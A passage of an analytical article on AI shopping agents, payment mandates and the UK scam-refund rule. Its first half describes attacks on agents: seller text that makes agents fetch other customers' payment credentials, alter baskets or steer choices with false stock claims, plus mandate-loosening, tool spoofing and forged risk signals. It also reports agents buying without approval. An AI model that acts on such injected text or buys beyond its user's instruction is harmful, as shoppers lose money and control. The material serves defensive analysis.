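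The high band starts at 7.0, so this threat only just qualifies. Eight outside experts scored a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original score. The scores are fairly reproducible, but they rank severity and don't measure how often an attack would work.

Five demonstrations cover all eight high-rated threats:

| Attacker | Method | Result | Proposed fix |
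|---|---|---|---|
| A merchant | Supplies terms and quotes that loosen the draft mandate | The user signs an $80 cap for a $50 purchase | The approval screen refuses a cap above the user's limit |
| A rival seller on a shared platform | Sets up a tool whose name resembles the real one and collects transaction details | The seller can trigger functions reserved for the wallet company | Tie each tool to one server and verify the caller's role |
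| A merchant that shares a wallet company with others | Looks up other shops' transactions | It obtains a payment token belonging to a rival's customer | Record which shop each token belongs to |
| Someone who intercepts the agent's search for a merchant | Answers with a near-identical protocol address | The purchase falls back to version 0.1 and loses its replay defences | Accept only the exact address |
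| A thief with a stolen card | Has their own agent report a low fraud risk | The payment company skips the extra identity check | Accept risk data only if an authorised source signed it |

The thief's attack defeats strong authentication directly. In Google's reference code, the shopping agent supplies the risk data and nobody verifies its origin. The thief's agent can falsely report that the cardholder has already passed an extra check, so the processor skips the one-time code, which the thief doesn't have.

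The merchant's attack is the one that changes the user's instructions:

1. A software update weakens the part of the agent that compares draft mandates with the user's request.
2. The user asks for one camera for no more than $50.
3. The seller's terms claim that the purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and its quote gives a range of $50 to $80 with no payee.
4. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 cap and no restriction on who receives the money.
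5. The approval screen shows both facts. The user sees the seller's explanation and no warning, and approves.
6. The seller charges $80 for the camera.

This attack works only if the agent is weakened and the user misses the $80 shown on the screen. The experiments on approvals suggest that many users read carelessly.

### A false fact in a product description

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (September 2026), Louck, Dvir and Stulman measured how often such attacks work. They ran Google's unmodified reference code for version 0.2 and let a malicious merchant write its own product descriptions. The main tests used Gemini Flash-Lite models, the small, cheap Google models that AP2's sample agents run on.

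| Attack | What the seller's text does | Model | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential lookup | Tells the agent to fetch another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Altered basket | Tells the agent to add an item, change a price or pay someone else | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Steered choice | Makes a false claim that favours a dearer product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

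Louck and colleagues reached the first two rates by rewriting the attacks over three rounds. Success rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for the credential lookup and from 14% to 34% to 56% for the altered basket. The sample agent also left the mandate's limits empty. It is the version for a user who is present, so she would see the basket before paying and might well notice an item she had not asked for.

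A shopper would have much more trouble noticing a steered choice. Suppose she asks for a cordless drill, and a shop sells two that would do, at £90 and £140. The seller's text falsely says that the shop no longer stocks the £90 drill and has replaced it with the £140 one. The agent recommends the £140 drill and adds it to the basket at its listed price. The merchant signs the basket, the fingerprints match, the payment is going to the right company, and the amount is correct. The shopper sees a suitable drill at the shop's real price.

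AI companies train models to ignore instructions that appear in web pages, but this text only makes a claim about the stock, and the agent draws a sensible conclusion from it. A filter cannot simply block such claims either, because honest shops regularly discontinue products and an agent that ignored their notices would shop badly.

Louck and colleagues tried the steered choice on 17 Google models, and it succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time. It succeeded 41.1% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which instead declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product.

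The Claude result suggests that developers can train a model to treat a seller's claim as something to verify. But a shopper would have trouble picking a resistant model, because neither the maker nor the price is a reliable guide. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on false claims in 9 of 32 similar scenarios. Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the option it was steered toward 67.1% of the time. Newer models may resist better, but the newer of the two Flash-Lite models was about three times as susceptible as the older one.

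The attack also worked on Google's own consumer assistant when the assistant read the false claim on a web page. It recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the claim's wording, and never did so when the page did not contain the claim. When the researchers pasted the claim into the chat instead, the assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. The assistant only made recommendations and did not buy anything.

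### What the proposed defence blocks

Louck and colleagues propose a defence, A-VIP, that mostly ignores what the seller's text says and checks its effects. It has a separate control for each attack:

- **Credential lookup.** The agent never handles a customer's account identifier. It asks for payment details using only its current session, and receives a single-use token that works for one basket and one merchant. It therefore cannot ask for someone else's.
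- **Altered basket.** The software records the listing when the agent sees it. It then rejects a basket that contains an item or price that was not in the listing, a quantity above the user's request, a total that does not add up, or a payee other than the shop that displayed the goods.
- **Steered choice.** If the user has set no budget, the software finds the cheapest product that meets her request and asks her to confirm anything dearer.

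The first two controls blocked their attacks without rejecting any genuine purchase. By contrast, a filter for suspicious wording wrongly flagged 12% of harmless text in a stress test. Attackers who could see its verdicts rewrote 79% of the basket instructions to get past it.

The structural checks rejected none of the 68 baskets that resulted from successful steering, because each held a real product at its listed price. The confirmation rule sent all 68 to the user, but it also interrupted harmless requests. Of 24 harmless requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, the rule asked for confirmation in all 16 that gave no budget and in none of the 8 that gave one.

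Louck and colleagues argue that a stated budget removes these interruptions without weakening the defence. That seems right only if the budget is tight. As they describe the rule, a user who allowed $500 for a laptop would not be consulted if a seller steered her agent from a $380 model to a $480 one. If the software consulted her anyway, the interruptions would return.

The confirmation can also fail, because people often approve things they did not ask for, as in Yan's experiment. Someone who reads the request carefully may still believe the seller, since she can't check what is in stock any better than the agent can. The rule isn't triggered if the promoted product is also the cheapest, or if the seller has bundled an unwanted accessory into a single item.

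Google accepted the credential lookup as a moderate-severity bug. Its review of the steered choice was still open when Louck and colleagues wrote.

### Wrong purchases with no attacker

Agents also buy the wrong things when no criminal is involved. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), a columnist describes asking Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs near his home. It bought a dozen for $31.43 without his approval, which OpenAI's safety rules should have prevented.

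Luitel (2026) describes a similar hypothetical case in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one. The shop has a record of a valid order from her account, the agent's provider has her instruction, and the payment company has the charge. All three records can be accurate, yet nothing connects the charge to the task. Luitel suggests giving each task a reference number that appears in every company's records, and having the shop check the user's signed rule before it takes the order.

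Mandates handle this kind of error well. If the user has signed only an instruction to search, no mandate covers a purchase and the agent cannot obtain a payment token. But this works only where the shop or wallet requires a mandate. Many agents already have a saved card or an open login and can buy without one.

A user who did want to buy but left something out is harder to deal with. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Visa tested this with 22 agents, each of which went on 15 shopping trips for a TV, a laptop or a hair appliance. Another AI system played the shopper and revealed only some of its needs. The TV, for example, had to work with a child's games console and come with a 30-day return window. To succeed, an agent had to draw out the missing needs and buy a product that met them.

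The agents succeeded on about 57% of trips. The best two, which ran on Google and Meta models, succeeded on 82%. The five most expensive models averaged 67% and the five cheapest 50%. Some of the failures happened because the agent suggested nothing suitable, not because it bought the wrong thing. But a TV that did not work with the console could still have matched a mandate for "one television, up to $600". A signature cannot protect a requirement the user never mentioned, but the agent might uncover it by asking a good question.

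People reject about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest, according to Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*. This is not an error rate, since shoppers also turn down most of what they see in ordinary shops, but it does show how much filtering people do before buying. An agent that buys alone has to do that filtering for them. Some retailers warn customers that an agent may get this wrong. TechSpot reports that Target's terms do not guarantee that an agent will act "exactly as you intend" and that customers must pay for wrong orders, though the usual returns policy applies.

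### Limits on spending and limits on choice

Louck and colleagues also tested what AP2's own limits would have caught. They applied a list of allowed payees and a price cap to the bad baskets that 27 models had produced.

| What went wrong | Cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| The money would go to the attacker | 634 | The payee list blocked all of them |
| The price rose from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A cap at the requested price blocked all of them |
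| The basket gained an extra item, but the total stayed the same | 597 | The cap blocked none of them |
| The agent chose a dearer product | 567 | A tight cap blocked all of them, but a generous budget would not |

Limits are therefore very good at stopping theft and overcharging if the user sets them and the companies enforce them. AP2's item list, which this test did not include, would probably catch the extra items as well. If the agent makes a poor choice within the budget, the cap still ensures the user cannot lose more than she agreed to spend.

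A cap tight enough to prevent steering is harder to set, because the user has to know what the right product costs, and someone who knows that has already done much of the shopping. The man who wanted concert tickets had done so. His mandate fixed the seats, the seller and the price, which left the agent little to decide, so his signature came close to a decision about the purchase. The woman with the leaking roof could set only a cap of £5,000. Her signature was real evidence that she wanted a roofer, but almost no evidence that she wanted the one the agent chose.

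Supporters of mandates can fairly answer that choosing to delegate is also a decision. Someone who sends a friend out with £500 to buy a television accepts that the friend may pick a different one than they would have. This is a good argument for honest mistakes, especially when the sums are small and the goods are returnable, but it is less convincing when the seller has supplied the agent's reasons. A friend who hears that the cheaper television is out of stock can look along the shelf or try another shop. Of the AI models that faced the steered choice, only Claude Opus 5 regularly did anything similar.

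A cap also limits only what each shopper spends. If a seller steers 10,000 agents towards a drill that costs £50 more, it takes an extra £500,000 without exceeding anyone's limit. Each customer has a working drill and little reason to complain. If one did, the signed file would show an allowed seller, a correct price and a purchase within her budget, but probably not the false claim about the stock.

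## Whether making banks reimburse victims reduces fraud

The UK offers the best available test of whether making banks liable can prevent fraud that authentication cannot. Since October 2024, its banks have had to refund most customers tricked by fraudsters into making a domestic transfer, and Seers describes the UK as the only country to require this.

The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to study the rule's first year. The firm's *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies*, published on 1 July 2026, found that scam losses had fallen by about £73 million a year. In June, UK Finance had reported that APP losses rose 19% in 2025. Both figures can be right because they cover different payments and dates.

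### How Frontier measured the effect

Many victims already got refunds before the rule. Under a voluntary code, which covered around 90% of relevant payments by 2022, banks refunded 68% of what their customers lost in 2023, according to Frontier Economics. Firms outside the code refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own guarantee. The rule also covered firms that had not signed the code, and it made the receiving bank pay half of each refund. Because many banks already bore some liability, Frontier measured the effect of extending it to more firms.

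It collected monthly records from 23 payment firms, which handle 95% of transfers through Faster Payments, and held 25 interviews with banks, consumer groups and others. It then estimated the change in losses as follows:

1. It dated each scam by the day the customer paid.
2. It counted only losses that victims reported within six months. Firms supplied the data in December 2025, when many scams from that summer had not yet come to light, so a full count would have made recent months look better than they were.
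3. It compared the year from October 2024 with April to December 2023. It treated the months in between as a transition, because banks knew the rule was coming and had begun to prepare.
4. It adjusted for the season, because losses peak every summer.

Losses in an average month were 21% lower after the rule began, which is where the £73 million comes from.

The main weakness is that every firm came under the rule on the same day, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier instead looked at whether fraud fell most at the firms that stood to lose the most. It measured each firm's fraud as a share of the money it sent or received.

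| | Five firms with the highest fraud rates before the rule | Five firms with the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud received | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, and at some firms not at all |
| Fraud sent | Fell by 43% to 88% | Ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

This is the best evidence that the rule mattered, but some of the pattern would probably have appeared without it. A firm with an exceptionally bad 2023 was likely to improve, and firms with weak controls had the most room to catch up.

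Two other measures took effect in the same month. The regulator extended Confirmation of Payee, the payee-name check, to more firms, and from 30 October 2024 a new law let banks hold suspicious payments for longer. Frontier replies that the largest banks had used the name check since 2020, so most of its effect came earlier. That argument is reasonable for the market as a whole but weaker for firms that adopted the check late, which may include some of those with the steepest falls.

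Frontier concludes that the rule drove the fall "at least partially" but that it cannot be definitive about the size of the effect. The Payment Systems Regulator was less careful in its announcement, describing the drop as "due to the policy".

The estimate could also be too low. Frontier assumes that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule, but online payments were growing and criminals were getting better AI tools. If fraud would otherwise have risen, the rule prevented more than £73 million of losses.

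### What banks and customers did differently

Banks said they had built better systems for spotting unusual payments, targeted their warnings more closely and set up specialist teams to talk to customers while a scam is under way. They had also begun to look harder at incoming money, to find the accounts criminals use to collect it. Hardly any of the changes they described concern how a customer logs in or approves a payment.

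Firms outside the old code made the biggest changes. One told Frontier that the new exposure led its chief executive to order a review, which produced new fraud models, a way to hold risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming transfers. Its losses were around 50% below its forecast. Banks that had signed the code mostly said they would have made similar investments anyway, though the rule sped some up. The rule's effect on these banks was clearest on the receiving side, where they had previously paid little.

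Prevention matters because banks seldom get the money back. Sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

Frontier estimates that there were about 34,800 fewer scam cases a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, but rose again in the spring and summer of 2025. Most of that increase came from small purchase and advance fee scams, and part of it came from criminals asking for several small payments instead of one large one.

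Critics of the rule feared that customers would grow careless once they expected refunds. Banks have rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of caution, and the Payment Systems Regulator puts the figure for early 2026 at 2%. But rejections depend on the bank as well as the customer. One firm used this ground in more than a quarter of cases, while others never used it. Banks complained that it was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. They rejected another 0.2% of claims because the customer had invented the scam, though a few firms suspect that customers invent more scams than the firms can prove.

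In a survey of 1,448 adults, the Payment Systems Regulator found that 71% did not know about the reimbursement rule and that 49% of victims had not tried to get their money back. People cannot take more risks because of a rule they have never heard of, so its first year offers little evidence about how they will behave once most people know about it.

### Why UK Finance counted a rise

UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. Suppose a man paid into a fake investment fund in March 2024 and discovered the fraud in September 2025. UK Finance would add his loss to the 2025 total, although he paid before the rule began. Frontier would date the loss to March 2024 but exclude it from the comparison because he took more than six months to report it.

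Such delays are common. Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, found an average delay of 18 months across 594 investment cases, though its clients may not be typical. UK Finance reports that investment scam losses rose 40% in 2025, accounting for about £63 million of the £92 million increase in all APP losses. Excluding investment scams, APP losses rose about 9%. When Frontier left out those scams and re-dated its data by when victims made their claims, its trends broadly matched UK Finance's.

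UK Finance objects that Frontier's method misses slow scams, which are growing fastest. Frontier accepts that it cannot yet measure them, but in one calculation it assumes they fell as much as other scams, on the grounds that banks have at least as much reason to prevent large losses. This adds £18 million to the yearly saving. The assumption looks generous, because a bank owes nothing if the customer takes more than 13 months to claim, so the rule gives banks the least reason to stop the scams that take longest to discover.

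The two counts also cover different payments. Frontier includes only domestic transfers that consumers, very small businesses and small charities make through Faster Payments. UK Finance also includes payments by larger businesses, international payments and payments through other systems. The last two categories made up £116 million of its 2025 figure.

Some fraud may have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Consumers' losses on international transfers were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, it offset more than half of the £73 million saving. The comparison is rough because the international figures use claim dates.

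Estimated losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million over the same period, but they were already rising before the regulator settled the rule, and Frontier's data include many of these losses. Same-bank transfers, which the rule also leaves out, account for too little fraud to change the overall result. Neither count includes card payments, so neither would show fraud that had moved to cards.

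Whether the rule was worth its cost depends largely on displacement. Banks spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and reporting, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding the assumed £18 million from slow scams and subtracting the £39 million of international losses changes the result to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

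Newer figures are less favourable, with Business Quarter reporting that APP losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier and that cases rose 25%, to 138,345. Late reporting explains less of the rise as time passes, because with an average delay of 18 months, investment claims that banks closed in early 2026 would concern payments made around when the rule began.

The regulator's figures are also inconclusive. Refunds under the rule reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest yet. But the figures leave out payments made before 7 October 2024, so scams that unfold slowly were bound to build up in them over time. For the same reason, the drop in claims of around 15% in the rule's first nine months, which the regulator announced in 2025, was weak evidence of success. The regulator warned against direct comparison with earlier data because the definition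 of a scam had changed as well.

The regulator was defending its own rule, and UK Finance represents the firms that pay the refunds, so both have an interest in the answer. Most likely, the rule reduced fraud on the payments it covers, by an uncertain amount, while total fraud kept growing.

### Why the refund rate is 61%, 65%, 88% or 97%

Published refund rates differ mainly because they divide by different totals.

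| Rate | Who reports it | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | UK Finance, for 2025 | All reported APP losses, including those of businesses and on payments abroad |
| 65%, up from 54% before the rule | Frontier, for January to September 2025 | Domestic scam losses through Faster Payments, including most of those the rule excludes |
| 88% | The regulator, for October 2024 to March 2026 | Losses in claims that banks accepted as reimbursable |
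| 97% | The regulator, in July 2026 | Claims "in-scope of the policy", with no method given |

Suppose five people each lose £1,000. Three paid a fraudster's UK account, and their banks refund them £900 each after deducting the £100 excess. The fourth moved money to her own cryptocurrency account, from which the fraudster took it, and the fifth paid an account abroad, and neither gets a refund. The banks have returned £2,700. The regulator's method counts only the £3,000 in reimbursable claims, which gives a rate of 90%. Frontier's method also includes the fourth victim's loss, which gives about 68% of £4,000, and UK Finance's includes all five losses, which gives 54% of £5,000.

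The 97% may be a share of claims rather than money. By that measure, the rate in the example would be 100%, because all three eligible victims got a refund. A share of claims would also fit with banks rejecting roughly 3% of claims for lack of caution, but the regulator has not explained the calculation.

A victim deciding whether to report a scam cares most about what her own bank does. Frontier found that firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses. Differences in record-keeping explain part of that range, but firms also make different choices. Firms that had not signed the old code deducted the excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% at firms that had.

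### The regulator's planned changes

The Payment Systems Regulator does not appear to have opened its planned December 2026 consultation by the start of the month. The consultation is due to cover slow claims, clearer guidance for banks, and how to treat money that fraudsters pay back to victims as fake investment returns. It would also consider collecting annual data on the platforms criminals use to reach people. A decision is due in May 2027, and any changes would take effect within six months of it.

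The regulator also said it would discuss the 13-month deadline with banks and consumer groups over the summer. If investment victims really take 18 months on average to report, many of them will miss it. Frontier could not measure this because its data cover only the rule's first 12 months.

The UK government's *A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation* sets out a plan to move the Payment Systems Regulator's functions into the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which would eventually run the reimbursement rule.

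### Would the same approach work for AI agents?

The receiving banks are the most useful precedent for AI providers. Before the reimbursement rule, they bore little of the loss, although they could see the criminals' accounts and the sending bank could not. Once they had to pay half, the ones with the worst records cut the fraud they received by at least 52%. An AI provider also has information that the customer's bank lacks, including the user's instructions and the web pages the agent read. Providers also have room to improve, because some AI models resist sellers' false claims far better than others.

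But the regulator could make receiving banks pay because they already belonged to the payment system. AI providers usually do not, and neither do the online platforms and phone networks where about three-quarters of APP cases began in the first half of 2026. The rule gives those platforms and networks no reason to act, and some of Frontier's interviewees thought this limited what the rule could achieve.

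If banks alone had to refund agents' mistakes, they would reduce losses, for example by blocking agents or demanding a fingerprint for every new payee, but users would then lose much of the benefit of having an agent. Some of Frontier's interviewees already worry that the existing rule will lead firms to drop riskier customers.

The FCA may be able to regulate some agent providers. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the planned framework will cover agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. In November the FCA published guidance for technology companies whose agents may be providing regulated financial services, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (2026). A provider that needed the FCA's permission to operate would be much easier to hold to a rule on who bears losses than one that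 only supplies software.

The cost of handling claims is another problem. Frontier estimates that the UK rule adds £13 million to £14 million a year in administration and reporting. Customers make about 292,000 claims a year, so each claim costs roughly £45 to handle. That is small compared with the average APP loss, but it would be a large share of the amount at stake in a dispute over a baggage fee.

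A refund rule also works only if victims notice their loss and ask for the money back. Half of the scam victims in the regulator's survey never asked, and a shopper whose agent bought the £140 drill because of a false claim about stock would not know she had grounds to ask.
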